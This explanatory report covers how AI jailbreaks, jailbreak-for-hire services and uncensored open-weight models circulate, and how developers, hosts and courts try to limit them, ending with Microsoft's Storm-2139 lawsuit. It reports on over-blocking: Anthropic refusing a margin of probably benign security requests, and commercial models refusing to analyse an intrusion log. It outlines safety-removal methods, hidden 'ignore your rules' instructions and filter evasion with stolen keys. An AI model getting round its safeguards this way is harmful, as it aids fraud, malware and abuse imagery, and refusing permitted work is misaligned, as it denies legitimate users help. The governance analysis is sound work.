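# Governing the spread of AI jailbreak kits and safety-removal recipes

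## What circulates and where it can be stopped

Developers train and configure AI models to refuse certain requests, such as those for instructions for making explosives or for working malicious software. Other people find ways around the refusals and pass them on as forum posts, paid subscriptions, or altered copies of models that answer everything. Courts, companies and governments have begun trying to limit this trade, which is part hobby and part crime. This is difficult because security staff, researchers and novelists want some of the same material as fraudsters, and because most of it is as easy to copy as any other file.

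### How a model comes to refuse

A model's first training, on a vast body of text, gives it knowledge and fluency but does not reliably teach it to refuse requests. Developers train it to do that afterwards. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* describes large numbers of workers who show models when and how to turn a request down. Because examples never cover every wording, developers also gather attacks that have worked and train the model to resist them, but new attacks follow. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped prepare, calls this a game of cat and mouse and mentions one project that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

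Developers supplement training with other protections. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also uses classifiers (separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests), controls on who gets access, and monitoring after the fact. The term "safeguards" covers all of these, including training.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards without changing the model itself. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, separates universal jailbreaks, where the same added text unlocks many different requests, from narrow ones that work for one or a few. It also explains why jailbreaks keep appearing. A model learns the line between allowed and forbidden from examples, so it only approximates that line, and people can find the places where the approximation is wrong. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that more than 1,700 hours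 of attempts had produced no universal jailbreak of its newest defences. In April the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. Those testers were specialists, so their speed is a poor guide to what a casual user could manage, but once a specialist publishes a jailbreak, casual users can use it too.

### Closed and open-weight models

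A developer's options for dealing with a jailbreak depend on where the model runs. A closed model runs only on computers that its developer or a partner controls, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface, so the developer can read logs, ban an account, change a filter or switch the model off. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, and then run or alter the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that after release the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor users, tighten safeguards or withdraw the model.

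Filters go first, since whoever runs the file can leave them out. Refusal training stays, because it sits in the weights, but people with the weights can often undo it. They do this either by training the model further until it complies or by editing its parameters directly, a method that goes by the name of abliteration. Both count as safety removal, and both yield an uncensored model. (A few makers get there by another road and train a model from the start not to refuse.)

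Takedowns can make a published model harder to get, even though its release is irreversible. Bengio and colleagues accept that nobody can recall every copy, but they add that when a site such as Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, removes a file, many casual users face a significant barrier. Determined users will find a copy elsewhere, so how useful a takedown is depends on which of these groups one is worried about.

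There are still good reasons to publish weights. Users can keep sensitive data on their own machines, developers with little money can adapt a model to languages that large companies neglect, and no provider can change or withdraw the model they rely on.

### Four things that circulate

A jailbreak is text, or a short script that produces text, so it is easy to copy. Hobbyists, security researchers and criminals all write them. A jailbreak kit bundles several with instructions, for people who could not devise their own. The developer of a closed model can fix it for every user at once by training it against the prompt or teaching a filter to detect the prompt. All the copies in circulation then stop working, at least until someone rewords them. The developer of an open-weight model can publish an improved version but cannot make anyone install it.

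Jailbreak services sell access to models whose safeguards have already been bypassed or removed, so customers don't have to do it themselves. The underlying models vary, and sellers misdescribe them. Google found underground services that claimed to run an independent model but relied on jailbroken commercial ones. Rapid7, a security company, likewise describes the trade as having moved from standalone models towards thin wrappers around commercial ones. Even the access may be second-hand. Sophos, another security company, has seen sellers offer shared accounts and brokered keys, the credentials that let a program use a model. Other services run on uncensored models, which cybercriminals increasingly use, according to *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025). The remedy depends on the kind of model. Google can disable the accounts behind a service that uses its models, and it reports doing so.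 A service running an uncensored model on its own machines has no such account to disable, and an outsider may not know at first which kind of service it is.

Different people make and redistribute uncensored models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of several thousand such models, found that 61% of makers had published only one. Redistributors, most with no visible link to the maker, then compress the file to run on an ordinary computer and republish it, on average 2.4 times for each original. No software fix can reach those copies, but a host can delete them account by account.

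Anyone who has a tool or recipe for producing uncensored models can try it on each new open-weight model. Academics and hobbyist programmers write these tools, and the code spreads like any free software. Until late 2025 the work took some knowledge of a model's internals, but free software has since automated it. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that a laptop costing about $400 is now enough. Developers cannot patch other people's tools, but they can keep dangerous material out of their next model's training data, which is the main way to ensure that removing its refusals exposes less dangerous knowledge. This does nothing for models already published. For new ones, Bengio and colleagues report that it can prevent hostile retraining ten times more effectively than defences added later, though the model may lose some useful abilities.

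### One model's route from discovery to use

One case in the 10a Labs survey passes through nearly every point at which somebody could intervene. It begins in 2024, when a group of researchers published the finding that a small part of a model's internal machinery can determine whether it refuses. At that stage only the researchers could have held anything back, and the finding had obvious value for people trying to build sturdier safeguards. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that one of the researchers, Andrew Arditi, now feels "a bit torn" about the uncensored models that followed.

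The French company Mistral released an open-weight model. Its chance to intervene was before release, when it could choose the training data, test how easily the model's refusals could be removed, let outsiders audit it, or give it to small groups first. A commercial AI service later paid a well-known maker of uncensored models, who could have declined the work, to remove the refusals by combining retraining with parameter editing.

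The altered model then went up on Hugging Face, which could have refused or removed it. Redistributors soon made 73 compressed versions. 10a Labs argues that after this point, deleting the original removes only one of many copies. The survey suggests that redistribution is the tightest bottleneck, because three accounts produced about half of the compressed copies it found. That may be right, but those accounts lead because they have automated the work, and others could presumably do the same. One of the three has since vanished from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that copies of that account's models remain elsewhere.

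The service charges developers for access to its uncensored models, so a card company or bank could refuse to handle the payments. That is a serious threat to a registered business that wants to stay one, but a weaker threat to sellers who never relied on banks. Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* describes a chatbot for criminals that takes cryptocurrency through a checkout page made to look like an ordinary one. The chatbot also appears in Google's search results, so a search engine could also do a little to limit its reach.

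At the far end, 77 public software projects connect to the service or to its commissioned model. They include coding assistants, security tools and at least one imitation of a chatbot built for crime. Courts and police act mostly at this stage. A court can order a website shut or a seller to stop, and police can arrest people they can identify. But someone who runs the model offline at home leaves no company records for investigators to request.

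If the item had been a jailbreak for a closed model, the model's developer could have patched the weakness after publication, cut off the reseller's account during the sale and spotted the misuse in its logs.

### Who wants a model that does not refuse

The clearest legitimate demand comes from security testing. Companies hire people to break into their systems and report how they did it, and the requests those people type look just like a criminal's. According to Anthropic, the difference is who is doing the work and under what authority. A filter can rarely establish either from a prompt. Anthropic chose to block much of this work on its Claude Fable 5 model until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust. It also blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. That margin includes some incident response (working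 out what an intruder did), which Anthropic lists as a benign use.

In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff first sent the attacker's logs, which held more than 17,000 events, to leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. This is good evidence for keeping a capable open-weight model at hand. It is weaker evidence for uncensored models, because Hugging Face used the developer's own release, and AISI found that safeguards hardly got in the way when it tested the same model on hacking tasks. Hugging Face says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

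Safety researchers, including AISI's own staff, need weights they can inspect and alter. Police may want a model that will simulate a terrorist plot. Other people want models for fiction. Of the 1,643 public projects built on uncensored models that 10a Labs identified, 92 were for sexual role-play or storytelling. Far more were general chatbots (37%) or tools for processing documents (16%), which suggests that many people simply want a model that does not refuse requests. Some people object to the restrictions on principle. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a widely used safety-removal tool, complained to NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable to ask.

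The harms are as varied. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports on a subscription service that researchers found could generate malware. Rapid7 describes beginners using criminal chatbots to run large frauds in fluent local language. The link to open weights is unusually direct for abuse imagery. Altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to the second update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Evidence on violence is more anecdotal. NPR cites a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research a bombing. It also cites a researcher who worries less about the information such models provide than about the cheerful encouragement they give to isolated people.

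Nobody can say with much confidence how the two sides balance. 10a Labs classed a quarter of the projects it found as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. But a language model did the sorting, with no human check, and the figures count projects rather than users. Bengio and colleagues likewise find good documentation that AI-assisted crime in general happens, but little systematic data on how often.

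### Capability gain

To judge how much a jailbreak or uncensored model adds to these harms, we can look at its capability gain, which is what it lets a person do that they could not already do with other available tools. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and made it find the flaw when no other tool could, the gain would have been large. The same jailbreak today would produce the same answer, but the gain would be zero because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

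A jailbroken model's usefulness to an attacker also depends on the quality of its answers. If it gives ten answers and only an expert can tell which one works, the attacker still has to supply most of the expertise.

The same comparison, applied to the release of a whole model, is called marginal risk. Each release shifts the baseline for the next, so once a capable uncensored model is in circulation, a second adds little and a third less. Bengio and colleagues warn that every step can look acceptable while the total risk climbs. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with what is already available, so confident claims of large or negligible marginal risk deserve some suspicion.

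The baseline also moves fast. In mid-2026 AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on hacking tasks. AISI does not predict that this gap will hold. If it does, a jailbreak that gets something new from a closed model will keep its advantage for a few months, until people can get much the same from an open-weight model with its refusals removed. Patching the jailbreak would then delay access by those few months, and perhaps no longer.

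The measure is irrelevant to some harms. A faked sexual image injures the person in it no matter how many other programs could have produced it.

### What "governing circulation" covers

Governing the circulation of jailbreak kits and safety-removal recipes means limiting people's ability to make, share, sell, host or use them. The limits can come from a statute, a court order, a licence, a website's rules or a developer's own engineering. They differ in whom they catch. A trafficking ban, which is a law against making or distributing a tool, applies whether or not anyone has done harm with it, so it can be enforced early but can also catch academics and security testers. Limits on selling do not cover people who share the tools for free.

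To enforce its rules, a hosting site must judge what a file is for. Hugging Face forbids models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but someone who removes a model's refusals has not necessarily designed it for either purpose. Stokel-Walker found that in October 2026 the site removed a model whose maker had advertised it for offensive hacking, but left up others with similar descriptions. Hugging Face did not answer questions about the difference.

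Limits on use are the oldest kind, since fraud is a crime whether a person or a model wrote the email. They fit the harm most closely and don't restrict legitimate users such as novelists, but they tend to take effect after somebody has been hurt.

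## Jailbreak prompts and services: from free posts to subscriptions

Jailbreaks were free at first. After OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, users began posting prompts that bypassed its refusals on Reddit forums and in invitation-based chat servers on Discord. One Reddit forum for the hobby gained 12,800 members in six months. A paid trade followed in the spring of 2023 and now resembles an ordinary software business, with subscription tiers and status pages. There is much less evidence that the trade has become large or that its products work well.

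### Free sharing in 2023

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of these posts. It covered 15,140 prompts from Reddit, six Discord servers, three websites that gather prompts and two public datasets, all shared between December 2022 and December 2023. It classed 1,405 of them (about 9%) as jailbreaks, based mostly on labels that users had attached.

Many of the jailbreaks were variants of one another. The researchers sorted them into 131 families of similar prompts, which they call "communities". About nine in ten families had fewer than nine members. These small families were typically posted by two accounts and lasted about six weeks. The 11 larger ones lasted 208 days on average and appeared in seven sources. The oldest and most widespread family descends from DAN ("do anything now"), a prompt that first appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023.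 Shen and colleagues suspect that people copy and modify the prompts that work and soon forget the others.

Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak, 632 did so only once. But 28 accounts kept refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days and shared an average of nine each. The most prolific, on Discord, shared 36 over 250 days and adapted them from GPT-3.5 to newer models as these came out. At that average of nine, the 28 accounts supplied about 250 of the 1,405 jailbreaks, so most of the jailbreaks would have remained if a host had banned those accounts, though the ban might have slowed updates.

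The places where people shared jailbreaks also changed. Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord carried between 62% and 100% of each month's jailbreaks. From September, prompt-collection websites carried more than three-quarters. On these sites, users could package a jailbreak with a model, so a visitor only had to open the page and start typing. The older forums became places to advertise. Packaging made jailbreaks easier to use but also easier to control because, unlike a forum post, a chatbot on a website needs a working connection to a model, which the website or the model's developer can cut.

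The researchers tested prompts from the 11 largest jailbreak families on six models, using 390 questions in 13 categories that OpenAI's rules forbade. Five of the prompts got answers more than 95% of the time from both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of those had been online for over 240 days. The averages are harder to interpret because the categories include legal opinions and political lobbying, and GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak. The effect is clearer for questions about illegal activity, where GPT-3.5 answered about 5% without a jailbreak and 52% with a typical one.

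In November 2023, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-3.5, and the average success rate of the jailbreaks across all categories fell from 69% to 10%. When a prompt included some of the jailbreaks, the model refused even to add one and one, which suggests that OpenAI had found a way to recognise the texts themselves. Light rewording restored much of their effect. Still, the release disabled most of the jailbreaks posted over a year on every site at once, which no forum moderator could have done.

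Moderators can make jailbreaks harder to find. We can't tell from the 240 days whether any host had looked at the post and decided to keep it. Shen and colleagues alerted FlowGPT, the website with the most jailbreaks in their collection, and its security team opened an investigation. They also wrote to four model developers, and one had acknowledged the message by the time they submitted the paper.

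Stricter moderation of public sites would probably drive more sharing into closed groups. Some of this was already happening. People who shared one family of prompts on Discord asked others not to post them publicly, for fear of detection, and the prompts took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 to reach Reddit. A delay like that helps by keeping a jailbreak from casual users, but it also hides the jailbreak from developers who are looking for attacks to train against.

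### The first paid services

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) examines how people turned such prompts into products. Of the 212 malicious applications it covers, 198 were chatbots that people had put on two public platforms, FlowGPT and Quora's Poe. Only 14 were commercial services, so the total could easily give the wrong idea of the criminal market.

The researchers found the 14 in a search of nine underground marketplaces and forums that covered November 2022 to October 2023. Of the 13,353 listings they collected, 25 advertised such a service, and one vendor had posted 11 of those. The first appeared in April 2023, and the number grew quickly in July and August.

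The chatbots on public platforms seem to have had a much bigger audience. The 73 on FlowGPT averaged about 10,600 uses each, or about 770,000 in total. That average was nearly three times the figure for a sample of other bots on the site. We can't tell how many of those uses were related to crime. A bot was counted if a filter for sexual and other unsuitable content flagged its description and it then produced usable malware, a readable phishing email or a working fake web page at least once in three attempts. Its total would also include uses by people who only wanted sexual role-play.

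Most of the commercial services charged between about $65 and $199 a month. A few charged by the message or asked for a single payment, $10 in one case and $150 in another. Lin and colleagues point out that this is cheaper than conventional malware, citing a computer worm on sale for $399. The comparison makes the chatbots look like better value than they are, because the worm is a finished program and a chatbot may never produce one.

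The researchers paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and a third service in bitcoin but never received access to any of them, and other buyers complained of the same thing on the forums. Another vendor grew suspicious of their questions and refused to sell. They obtained nine of the 14 services, two of them as free samples.

The researchers put 31 malicious requests to each of the nine services three times. At the best service, two-thirds of the answers to malware requests contained code that would compile, meaning a computer could at least turn it into a program. At the worst, 5% did. Two services almost never produced a phishing email. In a harder test, the researchers asked for programs to exploit five specific known flaws, and seven of the 125 answers worked. Even that test left out the code an attacker would need to reach a real target. Price was not a guide to quality. A service that charged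 $120 a month did badly at everything, while one that charged a single payment of $10 did much better.

Antivirus scanners missed nearly all the malware that compiled. But the researchers did not establish that most of this code would do any damage, so some of the programs the scanners missed may have been harmless.

Customers could often have got the same thing for free. Lin and colleagues gathered 744 public jailbreaks and found that 96 still worked on GPT-3.5. The code they generated with these resembled the services' code more closely than code from one service resembled code from another. One service also appeared to use hidden instructions very similar to an already public jailbreak, so its customers were paying mainly for convenience.

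Hosts were slow to act. One seller kept a demonstration bot on Poe from July to October 2023, against Poe's rules. All the shopfronts the researchers traced, some of which used mainstream web and payment services, were still online when the researchers submitted their paper. They gave Poe a list of offending bots, and Poe began to investigate.

### Two ways to supply a service

A seller can rent access to a closed model and add a jailbreak to every request before passing it on. The seller doesn't need powerful computers, and customers can use some of the world's best models as long as the developer doesn't step in. Some sellers use other people's access keys, a practice Microsoft has challenged in court.

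A seller who runs an uncensored model instead usually has a weaker product and has to pay for the computing, but only the web host, the payment company or the forum carrying the advertisement can intervene.

Lin and colleagues identified eight underlying models across the trade, along with 182 distinct jailbreaks. They stress how often sellers abuse "uncensored" models, but they use the word more broadly than most people do, to include two older OpenAI models that answered malicious requests without a jailbreak and that sellers could reach only through OpenAI. The researchers could name the model behind seven of the 14 services. Six of those services depended on OpenAI, and the other used an uncensored model that anyone could download. GPT-3.5 was also behind 174 of the 198 chatbots on public platforms. In 2023, OpenAI could therefore have disrupted most of the trade that had been traced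 to a supplier.

### WormGPT and its successors

WormGPT, a famous exception, appeared in June 2023 and ran on an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, according to The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*. Because the weights were public, EleutherAI could not withdraw the model. A subscription cost €100 a month. Lin and colleagues traced two of the seller's cryptocurrency addresses and found 84 payments, worth $28,325, between 20 July and 12 September. That is good money for a small project, but it implies at most 84 customers. Some buyers, including the researchers, paid and received nothing.

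The journalist Brian Krebs identified the man behind WormGPT, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer. By August 2023 the programmer was adding restrictions and told Krebs on Security (2023) that the service was turning into "a more controlled environment". According to Sophos, the project then closed, ostensibly because the press attention had alarmed its developers. Exposure of this kind works on sellers who have a reputation to protect, but probably not on those who stay anonymous.

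It also made the brand worth copying. Other sellers soon offered their own WormGPTs, typically for €60 to €100 a month or €550 a year, with private installations at €5,000. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two that had gone on sale on BreachForums, a crime forum that users have revived after repeated police takedowns. One ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral, and the other on Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Both sellers had added hidden instructions that told an existing model to ignore its rules, rather than building their own.

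The two products looked alike to customers but differed in who could stop them. Vitaly Simonovich of Cato told The Record that xAI could in theory detect the hidden instructions and revoke the seller's keys, though he expected sellers to keep trying to get around such measures. Mistral can't do this to a seller who runs a private copy of Mixtral. Neither company answered The Record's questions, so it is unclear whether xAI tried.

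### Three products from 2026

In spring 2026, someone using the name Trim posted a free guide to jailbreaking Claude on a Russian-language crime forum. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) dates the post to 13 March, while *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) gives 31 March. Trim was new to the forum and said the aim was to earn trust. On 21 June, Trim returned with a product, an automated scanner that looks for weaknesses in websites. It combines Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5, an open-weight model, with 14 conventional scanning tools of the kind legitimate testers also use.

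Trim offered the first 50 testers free access to the platform and was looking for partners who could help make money from it, although Maor, who works for Cato, describes it as commercially deployed. The Claude key behind it reportedly cost $4 from a grey-market reseller. Anthropic could revoke that key and try to trace the reseller's supply, but it has no control over GLM-5. Neither Maor nor Mascellino gives a subscription price or mentions any action against Trim, and what they report about the scanner's performance comes largely from Trim's own posts.

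Kriminal, the chatbot with the imitation checkout page that Todd described, is sold on the open web. It has a free tier, subscriptions from $12.99 to $99 a month, and single messages for ten cents. Its operators advertise it as more than a jailbreak of somebody else's model. Researchers at ThreatDown, the business arm of the security company Malwarebytes, found a list of its suppliers in the code that the website sends to visitors' browsers (*How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*). Kriminal mainly uses Grok. It offers Claude for long documents, though the code doesn't show how it gets access, and a routing company supplies models from Mistral and Meta.

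ThreatDown argues that this patchwork makes Kriminal resilient, because each supplier sees only its own part and a complainant would have to approach a dozen companies. That seems too pessimistic, because if Grok is the main engine for every conversation, its developer could break most of the product by cutting off the operators' access, at least until they found another account or another model. It would also have grounds to do so, since Grok's terms forbid both jailbreaking and reselling its output, according to SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026). When that article appeared on 19 August, it was not publicly known whether the suppliers had acted.

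Five days later Sophos found a forum advertisement for Luciferus, pitched as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. The forum price was $35 to $75 a month, while the product's website listed prices of $22 to $47 and different tier names. Sophos could not explain the differences. The seller claimed to have a proprietary model, but Sophos believes, with low confidence, that it is a version of Qwen, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. If that is right, Alibaba cannot withdraw the model, and Markovic mentions no move by the forum or a web host to stop the sale. The only evidence that Luciferus can produce malware is some code that the cheapest tier returned in response to one request, and the researchers did not run that code.

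### How large and how dangerous

Most of what outsiders know about this market comes from companies that sell protection against cybercrime. These companies have good access to the forums, but they also have a reason to make the threat sound urgent. ThreatDown's article appears above an advertisement saying readers have six months to prepare. Maor calls Trim's career a blueprint that the entire criminal underground is beginning to follow, but one forum member is weak evidence for such a broad claim. Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, relays a security company's account of a surge in AI crime tools, and Help Net Security's *DIG AI* (2025) includes a warning that criminal AI will bring new threats to the Winter Olympics and the football World Cup.

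Some reports also repeat sellers' boasts. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) describes a forum member who claimed, a day after Anthropic released Fable 5, to have extracted and bypassed the model's hidden instructions. Such a post is poor evidence that the jailbreak works, though it does show that people want to be seen offering jailbreaks.

Others in the same industry are skeptical, and their view deserves some extra weight because it does less to help their sales. Sancho and Ciancaglini conclude plainly in *Hype vs. Reality* that generative AI has not disrupted the criminal underground as it has legitimate business. Rapid7 considers many of the services short-lived, deceptive or "opportunistic rebrands", although it thinks the demand is real.

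The market appears small, judging by the few figures available. Kriminal's operators claim on its homepage to have more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, or about eight messages per user. At ten cents each, the messages would have brought in about $1,840. Subscriptions may have brought in more, but ThreatDown calls Kriminal one of the most popular services of its kind, and the operators had an incentive to inflate their figures.

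Prices have also fallen, at least for the cheapest tiers. MessiahGPT, which went on sale in 2026 (Ticong, 2026, *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware*), costs $8 a month, according to Antipov (2026) in *ChatGPT для плохих парней* ("ChatGPT for bad guys"). Few sellers in 2023 asked for less than $65. Competition from free material is a likely reason, since *Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports that criminals teach one another to build cheap substitutes for the paid services. Legal businesses also compete with these sellers, including Venice.ai, which CPO Magazine covers in *Black Hat Hackers Have Their First “Brand Name” AI Chatbot in Venice.ai*.

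The trade can still do harm. The best evidence that its products are weak dates from 2023, when the underlying models were also weak. A seller who jailbreaks Grok or Claude Opus 4.8 today gets far better answers without any more skill, for as long as the jailbreak works. The 2026 reports include too little testing to show how often jailbreaks keep working. Even a few customers could also do a lot of damage if a service helped them defraud people on a large scale.

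How much a paid service adds to a customer's capabilities depends on the tools connected to the model. A customer who gets only a chatbot could usually have found a free jailbreak or downloaded an uncensored model. Cisco Talos has seen sellers advertise connections to other tools, for instance to send email or check stolen card numbers. If those connections work, they would save a beginner from having to set them up. Sellers don't need great expertise to build such a service either. Xanthorox, a criminal chatbot that Trend Micro's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox* traces to a private Telegram channel in October 2024, gained a fearsome reputation in the international press. Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here—And Anyone Can Subscribe* found that its developer had a public page on GitHub, the main site for sharing software, and suggests that the real danger is how easily anyone can build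 and sell such a chatbot.

If so, closing one service will achieve little unless it also makes the next one harder to start. Developers of closed models can help by detecting resale across all their accounts. If they succeed, sellers would have a reason to switch to downloaded models, as the seller of Luciferus apparently has, and services built on those models will improve whenever someone releases a better open-weight model.

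## Microsoft's lawsuit against sellers of unfiltered AI access

A developer that cuts off a seller's account often doesn't know who the seller is, and the seller can usually open another. In December 2024 Microsoft instead sued ten people it could not yet name over a service that used keys stolen from its customers to let outsiders make forbidden images with its AI. A judge let Microsoft seize a website, and within ten weeks Microsoft had named four defendants. But most of its legal claims depend on the stolen keys, so they would be of little use against someone who posts a jailbreak for free.

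### Stolen keys and forbidden images

The group targeted Azure OpenAI, which lets businesses use OpenAI's models on Microsoft's computers. Anyone with a customer's key can use the service at the customer's expense. Programmers sometimes leave keys in published code, and thieves use programs to search for them. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the company noticed in late July 2024 that someone was making prohibited images with customers' keys. It did not know how the group had obtained all of them. In *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, Masada writes for the company's Digital Crimes Unit that the group exploited credentials from public websites.

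Buyers typed a description into the group's simple image-making program. The group's server then relayed the request to Microsoft under a stolen key and sent the picture back. The request appeared to Microsoft's systems to come from a legitimate customer.

Azure OpenAI still screens requests and results when someone uses a stolen key, and it may reword a request before the image model receives it. The group's program tried to prevent the rewording and showed users when the filter had rejected something, which helped them work out what would get through. It could also remove the hidden label that marks a picture as AI-generated. Microsoft says users made thousands of harmful images, often sexual ones of celebrities. The product therefore combined theft with jailbreaking, which the law treats very differently from each other.

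### Creators, providers and users

Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (Microsoft, 2025) divides its members into creators, providers and users. Creators wrote the tools, providers adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels, and users made the images.

On 27 February 2025 Microsoft named four alleged creators and providers: Arian Yadegarnia, Alan Krysiak, Ricky Yuen and Phát Phùng Tấn. It believes they live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. No court is known to have ruled on the allegations. Microsoft had also traced two people in Illinois and Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It dropped its claims against the person in Illinois, whom it had linked to the relay software, for a similar reason.

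Seven more defendants, still unnamed, were users. Microsoft accuses four of them of making degrading or sexual images of celebrities. It also sued the other three, although they did not appear to have made anything its terms forbid.

### The seven claims

Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, Microsoft must prove that the defendants intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, that this caused damage and loss, and that the loss reached $5,000 within a year. Microsoft counts its investigators' and outside lawyers' time towards that sum, so a large company can easily pass the threshold. Azure OpenAI is open only to customers who identify themselves, and the defendants allegedly got in by posing as somebody else, which would be just as unlawful if they had requested only harmless images.

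Two of Microsoft's claims rest on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans both circumventing technical locks on copyrighted works and trafficking in tools made mainly for that purpose. The copyrighted work is Microsoft's Azure software, and the main lock is its system of keys. Microsoft must show that the defendants got past the lock to win on circumvention, but to win on trafficking it need only show that they made, offered or supplied a tool primarily designed to do so. Either claim could bring between $500,000 and $6.25 million, at $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 violations.

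Microsoft also argues that defendants who defeated its filters reached parts of its software they couldn't otherwise have accessed. This is the only part of the lawsuit that treats bypassing safeguards as a legal wrong in itself. But Microsoft also relies on the stolen keys here, so a court could rule in its favor without deciding whether a content filter counts as an access control under copyright law.

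The trademark claim is the oddest. Azure OpenAI puts a hidden label containing Microsoft's name in each image, and Microsoft argues that people who find the name in an abusive picture may think the company made or approved it. Microsoft must show that such confusion is likely, but it also accuses the group of supplying software that could remove the label, and a picture without the label can't mislead anyone in this way. Where the label remains, it is accurate to the extent that Microsoft's service did produce the picture.

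To win its racketeering claim, Microsoft must prove that the defendants ran a continuing enterprise through a pattern of certain crimes. It alleges wire fraud and access-device fraud (here, the misuse of other people's credentials), both of which depend on the stolen keys. A win would triple the damages and let Microsoft treat programmers, sellers and some of the users as one organisation. The evidence for a single organisation looks weak, at least in the complaint. Most of the conduct it describes happened between July and September 2024, and the only personal tie it alleges is that at least two defendants are known associates.

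The last two claims fall under Virginia law. Trespass to chattels, an old remedy for interfering with someone's movable property, requires intentional, unauthorised use of Microsoft's computers and resulting injury. Tortious interference requires that the defendants knew of Microsoft's contracts with its customers and deliberately disrupted them, in this case by using up accounts the customers had paid for.

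### Seizing the website

Microsoft filed the original complaint under seal on 19 December 2024, so the defendants had no warning. The court in the Eastern District of Virginia issued a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) lists Michael Nachmanoff as the judge and dates the unsealing to 10 January 2025.

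The restraining order let Microsoft take over a website address and redirect its traffic to a server where investigators could study it. The company also won the right to demand records early and to have evidence preserved where the group's systems were hosted, a spokesperson told CyberScoop (*Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*). A GitHub repository was also taken down, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft claims its servers were illegally accessed to make unsafe AI content*.

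Virginia was a convenient place for Microsoft to sue because the organisations that run the .org and .net address systems are both based in Reston. Microsoft used their location to argue that the court had jurisdiction over people on other continents. Their location also makes a court order easier to carry out. In a malware case from June 2026, for example, Microsoft asked for an injunction requiring registries and registrars to transfer addresses to the company or disable them. Such an order can be carried out even if the owner of an address does not cooperate or reply. The method is much weaker against someone who sells through a private chat group or uses an address system outside the reach of American courts.

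Microsoft had already cancelled and replaced the stolen keys before the seizure, and this probably did more to stop the image-making. Microsoft says in the complaint that the intrusions would otherwise have continued beyond September 2024. It also alleges, without details, that the wider scheme went on until at least January 2025. The lawsuit's main contribution was helping to identify the people involved, as Microsoft credits "investigation and discovery" with revealing who several of the defendants were.

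Soon after the court papers became public, members of the group began speculating about who the unnamed defendants were, and someone posted Yadegarnia's first name and a link to a profile. Others published personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. Suspected members also emailed the lawyers to blame one another. One sent a tip about a relay said to have more than 3,500 users, but nobody appears to have confirmed it.

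Microsoft takes all this as proof of a powerful deterrent. It is fairly good evidence that people in the group feared being identified, but it doesn't show that they stopped. Microsoft has published no figures on sales or misuse before and after the seizure. It has published a figure for another group, Storm-1152, which sold fraudulent Microsoft accounts. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* reports that legal action combined with better detection cut fraudulent sign-ups by about 60%. But Microsoft's *Bold action against fraud* recounts that Storm-1152 tried to rebuild and the company had to sue again. In several older cases, a court-appointed monitor has helped Microsoft take over new addresses as they appear. Microsoft mentions no such arrangement for Storm-2139.

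Seizures can also hurt bystanders. In 2014, Microsoft tried to stop malware by taking control of addresses belonging to No-IP, a company with many ordinary customers. Commenters on Krebs on Security (2014) who said they were paying, legitimate users complained that they had lost service. The risk is larger for a platform where one abusive page sits among thousands of harmless ones than for a website that exists only to support a scheme.

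### Where the case stands

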